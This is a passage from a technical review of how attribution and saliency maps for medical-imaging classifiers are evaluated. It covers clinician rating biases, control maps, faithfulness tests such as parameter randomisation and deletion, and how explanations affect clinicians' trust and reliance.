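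Maliagkani and colleagues faced this problem with TRAST, their own method. They acknowledge that the first phase had no formal blinding and that one of its two reviewers, an AI specialist from the research team, may have introduced bias. The other reviewer, an ophthalmologist, had not helped develop the methods and didn't know that one was new. The two reviewers ranked the methods similarly, which makes it less likely that TRAST reached the second phase through favouritism alone.

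The second phase had better safeguards, namely the random order and a panel that didn't know about the new method. However, random order can't hide a method from someone who knows its blurry style. The article's acknowledgements list a retina specialist on the panel with the same surname and initial as one of the authors. If this is the same person, it still can't explain the result. TRAST led Grad-CAM++ by 0.82 points on average, and even if one of the 21 raters had given TRAST four points more on every scan, the lead among the other 20 would have been

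$$\frac{21 \times 0.82 - 4}{20} = 0.66$$

### Removing implausible maps before the panel sees them

The first phase of the same study marked down maps that highlighted areas outside the retina. This rule removes bad maps, but it would also remove a map that correctly showed the model relying on an artefact, which is a more serious problem than the choice of reviewers.

Maliagkani and colleagues resized each scan without changing its proportions and, where necessary, filled the rest of the square with black. If most scans of macular holes came from a machine that produces wider images, they would have thicker black bands, and a classifier could learn to diagnose a macular hole from the bands. A faithful map would highlight the bands and get a low score for marking a region with no anatomy. Methods that highlighted the retina, even though the classifier used the bands, would be kept, and the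 panel would then praise them.

Nothing in the article suggests that their classifier did this, but its accuracy fell from 97% in cross-validation to 91.8% on scans from another clinic. The drop could have many causes, including ordinary differences between patients and scanners, or the model's reliance on something peculiar to its training scans. Maps that highlight the background could help reveal such reliance.

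Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show that a plausibility check can reject a correct attribution map. They used a linear model that recognises handwritten digits, because each pixel's contribution to a linear model can be calculated exactly. They checked whether the pixel with the largest contribution lay inside a box around the digit, and it did in 100% of the images. They then altered the model so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to the score of every digit. The model's answers and its accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same, but the share of images that passed the check fell to zero. Both maps described their models exactly, yet a reviewer who screened for plausibility would have kept only the first.

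A formula can include a similar filter. In *ReLaX*, Wen, Sorenson and Ehrlich (2021) calculate what percentage of a map's attribution falls on each of seven retinal layers. They exclude the areas above and below the retina, which they consider generally less important and which are large enough to distort the percentages. If 70% of the attribution lay outside the retina, the remaining 30% would count as 100%, and the results could look like those of a classifier that used only the retina.

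Researchers have good reason to screen maps, since clinicians' time is limited and highlights outside the anatomy are often the fault of the attribution method. But it is safer to remove maps only for technical faults, such as an overlay shifted relative to the scan. Before excluding a method because its maps highlight the background, researchers should cover that background in a few scans and check whether the model's output changes.

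If the output does change, the model needs fixing. De Vries and colleagues describe COVID-19 studies in which researchers removed everything except the lungs from the CT scans beforehand, so that neither the classifier nor the attribution method could use other regions.

### A procedure for controlling bias

Researchers can deal with most of these problems while preparing the study:

1. **Keep developers off the panel.** They should take no part in screening either. Someone else should give the methods code names and prepare the forms, and the article should state any connection between raters and the research team.
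2. **Cross correct and wrong predictions with the maps.** Every method should appear with both kinds of prediction. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), a study of collapsed lungs, used blocks of eight images, with two correct detections, two correct all-clears, two false alarms and two misses in each.
3. **Hide the AI's diagnosis for some cases.** Half of the panel sees it for the odd-numbered scans and the other half for the even-numbered ones. Each map then gets ratings with and without the diagnosis, and no one has to rate it twice.
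4. **Randomise the order.** Each rater should get a different order of scans, and the position of the methods on the page should vary.
5. **Record the rater's own reading.** For a subset of scans, clinicians mark the disease before they see any map.
6. **Add control maps.** Raters score them along with the real ones, without knowing which is which.

Maps for wrong predictions matter too. Wen and colleagues point out that ophthalmologists approved the maps from an earlier OCT classifier by Tsuji and colleagues, but that the maps for its wrong predictions also highlighted the correct area.

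Raters who haven't seen the diagnosis can't judge whether a map agrees with it, so both halves of the panel must be asked a question that doesn't depend on it, such as "How much of the abnormal area does the map cover?" If a map averages 3.8 among raters who saw the diagnosis and 3.1 among those who didn't, seeing the diagnosis accounts for about 0.7 points.

Showing the methods in random order spreads the effects of fatigue and practice evenly across them. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI explanations for chest X-rays with 85 clinical participants, randomised the order of its four conditions and put three-minute breaks between them. The researchers also told participants repeatedly that each condition used a different AI model, so that a bad experience with one explanation would not affect opinions of the next. A rating study whose maps all come from the same classifier can't tell participants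 this, but it can include breaks.

Clinicians' own markings can help measure confirmation bias, although drawing them may also make raters more attached to their reading. When two clinicians mark different areas, researchers can check whether each prefers the map that matches their own marking. If so, part of the score depends on who is rating, since both clinicians saw the same maps from the same model. This check can't detect expectations that all clinicians share, so control maps are also needed.

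### What control maps can reveal

A control map provides a baseline by showing how high a score a map can get without information about the trained model's decision. *Two4Two* (2021) notes that many machine learning experiments with human participants include no baseline and only show that a method is feasible. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with attribution maps, finds that whether the maps seem useful depends heavily on what researchers compare them with.

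*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports experiments in which 1,150 online participants learned about a classifier. Some saw attribution maps, some had no explanation, and some saw a control map of what stands out visually in the image, calculated without the classifier. Those who saw the control map were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than those who had no explanation. A control map can therefore mislead people about the model, and a clinician who only has to say whether a map looks right may not notice.

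Three control maps are useful for medical images. The scores below are invented and come from a panel that rated all four maps of the same scans from 1 to 5:

| Map | How to make it | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Real map | Attribution method, trained network, predicted class | 3.6 |
| Map for another class | Same method and network, but for a diagnosis the model rejected | 3.5 |
| Edge detector | Highlight sharp changes in brightness, without using a network | 3.4 |
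| Untrained network | Same method, but with random weights in the network | 2.9 |

The method's average score was 3.6, and the edge detector's was 3.4. At most 0.2 points of the method's score can be due to information from the model, because the edge detector's map contains no such information. The true amount may be lower, since another map made without the model, such as a smoother one, might have scored above 3.4.

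The 0.2-point difference is also only an estimate. If 20 clinicians took part and the differences between their ratings of the two maps had a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.43. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 49 clinicians, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

If the gap is small, the high rating is no evidence that the method is faithful. The method may still be faithful, because a network may use the edges of a swelling, and a faithful map would then look like the output of an edge detector. A large gap doesn't prove faithfulness, because the real map may simply look better.

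An untrained network is a useful control because some methods produce plausible maps from the image and the network's structure alone. The parameter randomisation test is based on the same idea, but it compares maps from the trained and randomised networks directly instead of using clinicians' ratings.

The map for another class needs more care because it still comes from the trained network, so it controls only for the choice of diagnosis. Similar scores are also reasonable when two diseases affect the same part of the retina. This control is unnecessary for TRAST because its map is the same for every diagnosis.

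Control maps must have the same colours, smoothing and transparency as the real ones, or raters will recognise them. Three controls for each of 20 scans make 60 extra maps, which take only 15 minutes to rate at 15 seconds each. Raters should know in advance that some maps may not come from the trained model, but not which ones.

### When expectation is knowledge

Clinicians could fairly object to the word "bias". They expect a map to highlight the lesion because they know what disease looks like, and researchers ask them to rate maps because they have this knowledge. The surgeon who complained that a map neglected the most dangerous areas was applying surgical experience. In the facial phenotyping study, an expert saw highlighting around the eyes of a patient with Noonan syndrome and explained that downward-slanting eyes are a classic sign of the syndrome.

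Whether raters' expectations count as knowledge or bias depends on what the ratings are meant to compare. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two classifiers, and its attribution method has passed faithfulness tests on both. One classifier's maps highlight the lungs and the other's highlight the hospital marker. Radiologists who prefer the first classifier are using medical knowledge, and the hospital should listen to them. Wang and Wang similarly argue that explanations should reveal mismatches between a model and prior knowledge so that developers can fix the model.

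Knowing that pneumonia affects the lungs doesn't help radiologists judge whether a particular classifier uses the lung region of an image. When researchers compare several attribution methods on one classifier, radiologists' expectation that the maps should highlight the lungs therefore biases their ratings.

The Noonan example fits both descriptions. The expert's account of the syndrome is medically sound, and the AI's diagnosis was correct. But the map showed only that the eye region was important, and the expert added the detail about the eyes' slant.

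## Faithfulness tests and how their results compare with ratings

The Noonan expert could not tell from medical knowledge alone whether the network used the patient's eyes. Finding out requires an experiment on the network, and researchers commonly replace the network's weights, ask for a map of a different class, or remove the highlighted pixels. None of these experiments requires clinicians.

### Replacing the learned weights

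Adebayo and colleagues proposed the parameter randomisation test in a 2018 paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It works like this:

1. Compute the map for one image and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, leave the other layers alone, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and carry on until the whole network is random.
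4. Compare each new map with the original. The usual measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for two identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The last layer turns the network's features into a diagnosis, so the diagnosis is arbitrary after step 2. If the map still looks the same, it cannot be explaining the diagnosis.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the test on 200 photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two large networks that recognise everyday objects. Maps from Deep Taylor, guided backpropagation, DeConvNet and several other attribution methods had an SSIM close to 1 even when some of the convolutional layers were random too, while maps from the remaining methods changed.

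Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a programming error in the 2018 work, which had made guided backpropagation look even less sensitive to the weights than it is. When they randomised the last layer using their own code, the guided backpropagation maps still stayed the same.

A method can pass this test and still be useless. A program that scattered dots over the scan at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would pass. The test can be used to rule out unfaithful methods, but passing it doesn't show that a method is faithful.

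### Explaining a different class

In the second test, the researcher compares two maps from the same unaltered network, one for the predicted class and one for a class the network did not predict. Selvaraju and colleagues' "cat" and "dog" maps were an informal version of this test.

Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The methods that had failed the randomisation test produced nearly identical maps for the two classes, again with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

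Sixt and colleagues point out that the standard photograph collections show one object per picture, which helps to explain why few people had noticed that some maps don't depend on the class. If a picture contains only a cat, such a map will highlight the cat and look right. OCT scans with a single disease have the same weakness. A chest X-ray with both an enlarged heart and air around one lung is a much better test, because the maps for the two findings should highlight different places.

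### Deleting and inserting pixels

The third test changes the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used it on a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. In the deletion version, the researcher

1. divides the image into patches and ranks them by their score on the map,
2. removes the highest-scoring 5% and records the network's confidence in its class,
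3. removes the next 5%, and so on until nothing is left,
4. plots confidence against the share of the image removed and calculates the area under the curve.

With a faithful map, the confidence should fall early as patches are removed, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. Say an image has four patches and the network starts with a confidence of 0.90. Removing the patches in one map's order lowers the confidence to 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10, while another map's order lowers it to 0.85, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10. The areas are 0.31 and 0.61, so the first map was better at finding the patches that the network needed.

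The insertion test reverses the deletion test. It starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring patches first, so a large area under the curve is good.

Ayhan and colleagues replaced patches with noise, a form of deletion, and found that their OCT networks used the fovea. A map that clinicians would mark down can therefore score well on a deletion test.

### Why Deep Taylor loses track of the diagnosis

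Deep Taylor shares out relevance from each layer to the one below in proportion to the positive contributions. Each of these steps amounts to multiplying by a matrix $Z_l$ that has no negative entries. The whole backward pass is

$$R_{\text{pixels}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

where the starting vector $v$ holds the score of the class being explained and zeros for the other classes. The choice of diagnosis enters only through $v$.

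Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one, under mild conditions (for example, no two columns of the limiting matrix may be at right angles). A rank-one matrix can be written as $c\gamma^T$, a column times a row. Multiplying it by any vector gives

$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

The bracket is a single number, so it only makes the pattern $c$ brighter or dimmer. The display rescales every map, so the choice of class makes no visible difference.

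A small example shows how fast this happens. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$Z = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each unit passes two thirds of its relevance straight down and one third to its neighbour.

| Multiplications | Starting from class 1 | Starting from class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
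| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) |
| 4 | (0.506, 0.494) | (0.494, 0.506) |

The two classes start as far apart as possible, but each layer divides the difference between them by three, so they are almost the same after four layers.

The resulting map can still show a clear highlight. Suppose that in one more step the two units pass their relevance to three pixels, the first in shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and the second in shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The map for class 1 is then (0.701, 0.200, 0.099) and the map for class 2 is (0.699, 0.200, 0.101). Both clearly highlight the first pixel. A clinician would see a definite finding, but it comes from the image and the early layers and depends very little on which diagnosis is being explained.

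In a real network the matrices differ from layer to layer and depend on the image, so Sixt and colleagues measured the effect directly. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and calculated the cosine similarity of the results. This similarity rises from 0 to 0.9997 in the example above. In their networks it reached at least 0.99 for every method they analysed except DeepLIFT and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For the LRP version with Deep Taylor's rule, it exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. Convolutional layers slow the convergence because each unit shares relevance only with its neighbourhood.

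For example, the early layers of the pneumonia classifier that relies on the hospital's metal letter detect both the letter and the lung opacity, and its last layer sets how much each one counts. If the developer retrained only the last layer to use the opacity instead, the diagnosis would rest on different evidence, but a fully converged Deep Taylor map would not change.

DeepLIFT avoids the problem by also sending back negative contributions and letting them mix with the positive ones. When Sixt and colleagues blocked the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Negative entries can prevent convergence because they let a matrix rotate vectors. For instance, the matrix $\frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}4 & -3\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}$ turns every vector by the same angle, so two vectors at right angles stay at right angles however often it is applied. Negative entries don't always prevent convergence, though.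 A common LRP setting that includes them, with positive contributions weighted 2 and negative ones 1, still converged.

Other researchers have tried to repair these methods, for example by subtracting a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the difference between classes visible, but Sixt and colleagues found that it does not change the convergence, so the subtraction mostly magnifies a very small difference.

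### Why guided backpropagation fails

Guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero during the backward pass, which makes that pass nonlinear. The rank-one theorem therefore does not apply, because it requires a fixed chain of non-negative matrices. For this method, Sixt and colleagues cite an analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that it tends to reconstruct the input image.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain how that can happen even in an untrained network. A unit responds only if its pattern of weights resembles the image at least a little. Guided backpropagation takes the units that responded, discards those with a negative returning signal, and adds up the weight patterns of the rest. The patterns differ widely apart from their shared resemblance to the image, so when they are added,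 the differences cancel out and the resemblance remains. They prove that the resulting map is approximately the image itself for a network with one hidden layer and a very large number of random filters.

This fits Singh and colleagues' warning that guided backpropagation acts as an edge detector. The edges exist in the scan, and the method recovers them whether or not the model has been trained.

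Zheng and colleagues apply the same theory to Deep Taylor, as a rival to the rank-one account, and report that it predicts the methods' behaviour better. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a rating study, because on both accounts much of what a clinician sees in these maps would remain if the weights of the last layers, which decide the diagnosis, were random.

### Ratings and test results side by side

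The table compares the 14 eye clinicians' median ratings with the findings of Sixt and colleagues. "Fails" and "passes" give a method's result in Sixt and colleagues' tests. "No such defect" means they exempt the method or its family because it uses the ordinary gradient or treats the network as a black box.

| Method | Median rating, 0 to 5 | Sensitivity to later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 3.85 | Fails |
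| Guided backpropagation | 3.29 | Fails |
| SHAP, two sets of background images | 3.26 and 3.23 | No such defect |
| Integrated gradients | 2.50 | No such defect |
| Input times gradient | 2.50 | No such defect |
| LRP, Z rule | 2.50 | No such defect |
| DeepLIFT | 2.47 | Passes |
| SmoothGrad | 2.47 | No such defect |
| Gradient | 2.44 | No such defect |
| DeConvNet | 2.32 | Fails |
| Occlusion | 1.71 | No such defect |

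The two highest-rated methods both fail the faithfulness tests, but so does DeConvNet, which the clinicians rated below every other method except occlusion. SHAP, which does not fail in this way, came third. The ratings therefore did not track faithfulness in either direction, and they do not show that clinicians prefer unfaithful maps or that a high rating is a warning sign.

Deep Taylor's rating and its failure may both arise because it never passes back negative relevance. Its maps therefore have none of the blue speckle that some of the clinicians found distracting, but the same property makes the product of its matrices converge.

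The comparison has a serious weakness because its two columns come from different networks. Singh and colleagues used Inception-v3 on retinal scans, while Sixt and colleagues used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network on photographs. Deep Taylor probably has the defect on Inception-v3 too, since the theorem is about the method's rule rather than any particular images, but nobody measured how far it had converged there. Inception-v3 contains many convolutions that process one location at a time, and for those Sixt and colleagues expect convergence only within each location.

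The same name can also cover different methods. The LRP rules that failed the randomisation test separate positive from negative contributions and give the positive ones more weight, in the simplest case by ignoring the negative ones. Singh and colleagues used the Z rule and the closely related epsilon rule, which treat both kinds alike. In networks built from standard parts, the Z rule gives exactly the same map as input times gradient, and the clinicians' ratings of the two had the same overall median and range. A report that "LRP failed the randomisation test" therefore doesn't apply to a study that used a different rule. SHAP also has several versions, some of which use the network's internal workings, and Singh and colleagues don't say which one they ran.

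An attribution method without this defect can still miss important detail. For example, occlusion with a window 64 pixels wide responds to the whole network, including the last layer, but is far too coarse to show which of several small deposits the network used.

A better comparison would test the same maps that the clinicians rate. Testing 13 methods on 60 scans by deletion in steps of 5% would take 15,600 runs of the classifier and none of the clinicians' time. The researchers could then correlate the methods' average ratings with their deletion scores on the same network. None of the rating studies of retinal scans described so far did this.

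### What the tests might show for TRAST

Maliagkani and colleagues ran no faithfulness tests on TRAST, the method their 21 ophthalmologists preferred. The calculation they describe uses no class gradient. If it doesn't use a class score elsewhere, TRAST would fail the different-class test completely, and randomising only the final layers would not change its map. Randomising the transformer itself would probably change the map, because the tokens come from the transformer.

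This is an inference from the description, not a test result. The article also states that the maps for every method were generated for the predicted class, but for TRAST this may mean only that clinicians saw the map next to that diagnosis. The full mathematical definition in the supplement should show whether a class score plays any part. Computing maps of one scan for two different classes would also settle the question quickly.

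A map that ignores the class can still highlight what the network uses, so TRAST might do well on deletion. The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues gives some idea of how much class information contributes, because it compared ordinary Grad-CAM with a version averaged over all three classes. Ordinary Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.336 and the averaged version 0.475, compared with 0.512 for deleting patches at random. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage over random deletion therefore disappeared without class information, although the averaged version also treated negative gradients differently. Two methods based on the transformer's attention weights scored 0.407 and 0.413 without using class information.

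Poolpol and colleagues therefore recommend comparing class-specific methods only with each other, and methods that ignore the class only with each other. The ophthalmologists' comparison of TRAST with Grad-CAM++ probably mixed the two kinds. Mixing them is fair when the question is about appearance, but would not be in a faithfulness test.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Some critics argue that methods fail the randomisation test too easily. Zheng and colleagues summarise several of their objections, including that the result depends on how researchers process the maps before comparing them. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole Deep Taylor map, turning red into blue, so they compared the original with both the new map and its inverse and kept the higher SSIM. Without that step, the flipped maps would have counted as a large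 change, and Deep Taylor could have appeared to pass.

How much a map's insensitivity to later layers matters also depends on the task. If a disease shows up as simple local texture, the early layers may detect most of what the classifier needs, and a map that depends mainly on them is roughly right. Sixt and colleagues concede this for Alzheimer's disease, which affects the whole brain, so the scan contains no competing evidence that the map could confuse. The argument is weaker for a retinal classifier that distinguishes several diseases, because it does so in its last layers.

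According to Zheng and colleagues, Binder and colleagues object that randomisation tests and occlusion tests rank attribution methods differently. Binder and colleagues also show that randomising a network from the top tends to preserve the scale of its activations, so units that responded strongly before still contribute strongly afterwards. Part of the similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation would then come from how the test works rather than from a fault in the attribution method.

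Zheng and colleagues interpret a guided backpropagation or Deep Taylor map as showing the information from the image that the network uses in its decision, not a score for each pixel. That would explain why these methods often do well in tests that remove the highlighted pixels. The defence is reasonable, but it changes what the map means. A clinician who sees a map beside the word "drusen" wants to know why the model chose drusen over macular oedema, and a map of all the information the model used doesn't explain that choice.

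### Objections to deletion and insertion

When part of a scan is deleted, the network's confidence may fall because the lesion is gone or because the image no longer resembles those it was trained on. To measure how much the second cause matters, Poolpol and colleagues replaced the deleted patches in four ways. The figures are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout tracks attention through a transformer's layers and weights it by the class gradient.

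| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below the normal range | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White, far above the normal range | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Nothing: the network skips the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was hardly better than random order, because the network lost confidence whichever patches were blacked out. When the network skipped the patches instead, the gap between Grad-CAM and random order grew from 0.008 to 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues consider this the soundest option, but it works only for transformers, which process an image as separate patches. A convolutional network needs a value in every pixel.

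They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their numbers support a weaker claim for the best methods, because the same two lead in every row and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals. They used a single model, which classified only 57% of 116 test scans correctly, so the exact figures may not hold for a stronger model.

Random order is an essential baseline in these tests. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Brima and Atemkeng (2024) ran an insertion test on brain tumour MRI and chest X-rays, starting from a fully blurred image and restoring the pixels that each map ranked highest. Scored by the network's confidence in the class, random masks sometimes beat established attribution methods. The paper recommends combining such measurements with visual inspection. But inspection shows only whether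 a map is plausible, so it can't make up for a method's doing worse than chance at finding what the network uses.

An edge detector is another useful baseline. A network that recognises macular oedema relies on the swelling, which has strong edges. Deleting the patches with the strongest edges would therefore lower the network's confidence quickly, even though the edge detector has no access to the network. If an attribution method can't beat the edge detector's deletion score, its own score reflects how the disease looks more than how faithful the method is to the network.

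Some researchers avoid unnatural images by deleting the highlighted pixels from the training images as well and retraining the network. If accuracy stays high, the pixels can't have mattered much. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than random deletion in this test, so the test did not separate methods that ignore later layers from methods that don't. Retraining also produces a different network, which may have learned to use whatever was left, so a hospital learns little from the test about the software it is about to buy.

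### When two criteria disagree

Even with perfect replacements, two sound tests can give different maps the best score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this for three established criteria. One, sufficiency, corresponds roughly to insertion. It is the drop in the model's score when only the highlighted region remains visible, so a small drop is good. Another, comprehensiveness, corresponds roughly to deletion. It is the drop when the highlighted region is removed, so a large drop is good.

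Here is an invented case. A patient has an opacity in each lung, and the film carries the hospital's metal letter. The classifier in this case uses all three:

| What the classifier sees | Pneumonia probability |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Only the left opacity | 0.60 |
| Everything except the left opacity | 0.88 |
| Only the letter | 0.20 |
| Everything except the letter | 0.62 |

One map highlights the left opacity and another highlights the letter. The opacity map scores better on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better, with a drop of 0.30 against 0.70 for the letter map. The letter map scores better on comprehensiveness, where a larger drop is better, with a drop of 0.28 against 0.02 for the opacity map. This is because the right opacity makes up for the loss of the left one, but nothing replaces the letter.

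The third criterion, infidelity, checks the size of the scores. For a map $\phi$ and a change $I$ to the image $x$, it averages the squared gap between the drop that the map predicts and the drop in the model's score $s$:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The classifier that relies almost entirely on the letter had SHAP scores of 0.03 for the lungs and 0.67 for the edge of the film. Covering each region separately lowered its output by 0.02 and 0.66, respectively. Each score differs from the measured drop by 0.01, so the infidelity is 0.0001. Doubling both scores would raise the infidelity to 0.23, but clinicians would not see the difference on a display that rescales every map from 0 to 1. A deletion test would not detect it either, because it would remove the regions in the same order.

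Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. A faithful explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour, but this definition doesn't specify which behaviour, so anyone who picks a criterion has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. The paper's case study is about the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, but the same reasoning applies to medical imaging. A hospital that wants to know whether the classifier would still work on films without the letter should use comprehensiveness, which measures what happens when the letter is removed. A radiologist who wants to know whether the highlighted spot is enough to support the diagnosis should use sufficiency. Researchers should choose the criterion before they see the results, since a developer who tries all three can probably find one that favours their own method.

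### Attention maps in medical vision-language models

Newer systems called vision-language models answer written questions about a scan, such as "Is the heart enlarged?" They often come with a map of their attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each image patch as it writes the answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested on chest X-rays whether such maps highlight the patches that determine the answer.

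The researchers covered the patches of each X-ray with grey one at a time (256 patches for most models) and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. This gave a second map, showing which patches actually affected the answer. The rank correlation between the two maps was −0.10 for MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, −0.05 and −0.17 for two fine-tuned versions, and −0.12 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. These correlations are weak, whereas a faithful map should have a clearly positive one.

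One model, LLaVA-RAD, did have a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so covering patches made almost no difference and the attention map had very little to explain.

The maps also did poorly at locating findings. On 637 X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings, the coverage of MedGemma's maps was 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for a shifted box, and 0.052 for a random box far from the finding.

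Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM to show that their measurements can identify a good map, but these controls are less convincing than the main result. Both classifiers did better than chance on every measure of overlap with radiologists' outlines. However, one put only 20.9% of its attribution inside the outlines, and the paper's main criticism of the vision-language models is that none exceeded 22%. On an insertion test, the same classifier beat random order by just 0.024, no more than the largest effect among the vision-language models. The paper lists patch-by-patch correlations only for the vision-language models.

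The negative correlations did not recur on a second set of 300 questions, where the correlations for MedGemma's three versions were between 0.05 and 0.06. The safer conclusion is that attention and influence were almost unrelated. The models may still have used the right region in some cases. On one dataset, covering the radiologist's box had a much larger effect on CheXagent, a specialist chest X-ray model without accessible attention maps, than covering a random region of the same size. On another dataset, it had no clear effect.

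One of the study's results shows how a map can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. In the original MedGemma, the brightest point of the attention map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 7.2% of the findings, compared with 42.9% in the more heavily fine-tuned version. The study included no clinician ratings, but a radiologist comparing the two sets of maps would very likely prefer the second. Yet the correlation between the maps and the patches that affected the answer, measured on another set of X-rays, went from −0.10 to −0.17.

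## Trust, reliance and diagnostic accuracy

A radiologist who finds the fine-tuned MedGemma's maps more convincing may also follow the model's answers more often. That helps patients when the answers are right and harms them when they are wrong. Ratings of the maps can't show which effect is larger, so researchers have to record what clinicians decide with and without the maps.

### What clinicians say and what they do

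Self-reported trust is how confident clinicians say they are in a system. Some researchers measure it with a standard questionnaire. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues, for example, gave their seven radiologists the Explanation Satisfaction Scale alongside questions about trust. Other researchers ask about trust for every image. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians "How much do you trust the AI suggestion?" next to each breast ultrasound image, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely".

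In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists staged lung cancer with a simulated AI system and said how likely they would be to adopt it. Every type of explanation raised that likelihood compared with no explanation. However, these answers were only stated intentions, and the study did not record whether the explanations would lead radiologists to follow wrong advice.

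Reliance refers to clinicians' behaviour, and its simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the clinician's final diagnosis matches the AI's. This rate exaggerates reliance because a clinician may have reached the same diagnosis alone. Researchers can avoid this by recording the clinician's diagnosis before and after the AI's output appears.

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* reports an experiment with CT scans of the lungs. After seeing the AI's output, radiologists changed the nodules they had marked in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of the risk of cancer in 32, and their follow-up advice in 12. The type of AI output made no significant difference. The radiologists' confidence in the marked nodules changed in 82 assessments, rising in 75. So in at least 55 assessments the AI changed how sure the radiologists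 were without changing which nodules they marked. A questionnaire would detect this effect, which a count of changed diagnoses would miss.

Researchers then have to sort each change by whether the AI was right. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. An agreement rate doesn't separate the two, so it can't show whether clinicians relied on the system too much or too little.

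The form clinicians use to record their answers can also affect how much they rely on the AI. In Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who agreed with the AI could move on to the next image, but those who disagreed had to enter their own diagnosis. The extra step may have discouraged some from disagreeing.

### When more agreement means worse diagnoses

In an invented example, an AI system answers a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a tumour?", for 100 patients and gets 80 right. One group of readers sees its answers with map A, and a similar group sees them with map B.

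| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Total agreement with the AI | 93 | 80 |
| Correct diagnoses | 78 + 5 = 83 | 74 + 14 = 88 |

On a yes-or-no question, a reader who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so readers with map A corrected five of the AI's 20 errors and readers with map B corrected 14. Readers agree with the AI more often when they see map A, but they make worse diagnoses.

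Clinicians would probably rate map A higher on a trust questionnaire. Rezaeian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between how strongly clinicians agreed with the AI's suggestions and how much they said they trusted them.

Which map is better also depends on the AI. If $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, $r$ the share of right answers that readers follow, and $w$ the share of wrong answers that they follow, their accuracy is

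$$pr + (1-p)(1-w)$$

With map A, readers follow 97.5% of the AI's right answers instead of 92.5%, a gain of 5 percentage points, but they also follow 75% of its wrong answers instead of 30%, a loss of 45 points. If $p$ is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the gain and loss balance when $5p = 45(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.9$. If readers behaved the same way with a better AI, map A would lead to more correct diagnoses once the AI was right more than 90% of the time. A hospital therefore needs to check how accurate the AI was in a reliance study before applying the study's result. It should also look at which errors remain, because a missed tumour usually matters more than a false alarm.

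### What the review of 51 studies counted

Ud Din and colleagues sorted the results of their 51 studies by whether explanations had a positive effect. They included only studies that measured an outcome explicitly, for example with a questionnaire or a diagnostic test:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
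| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions and accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

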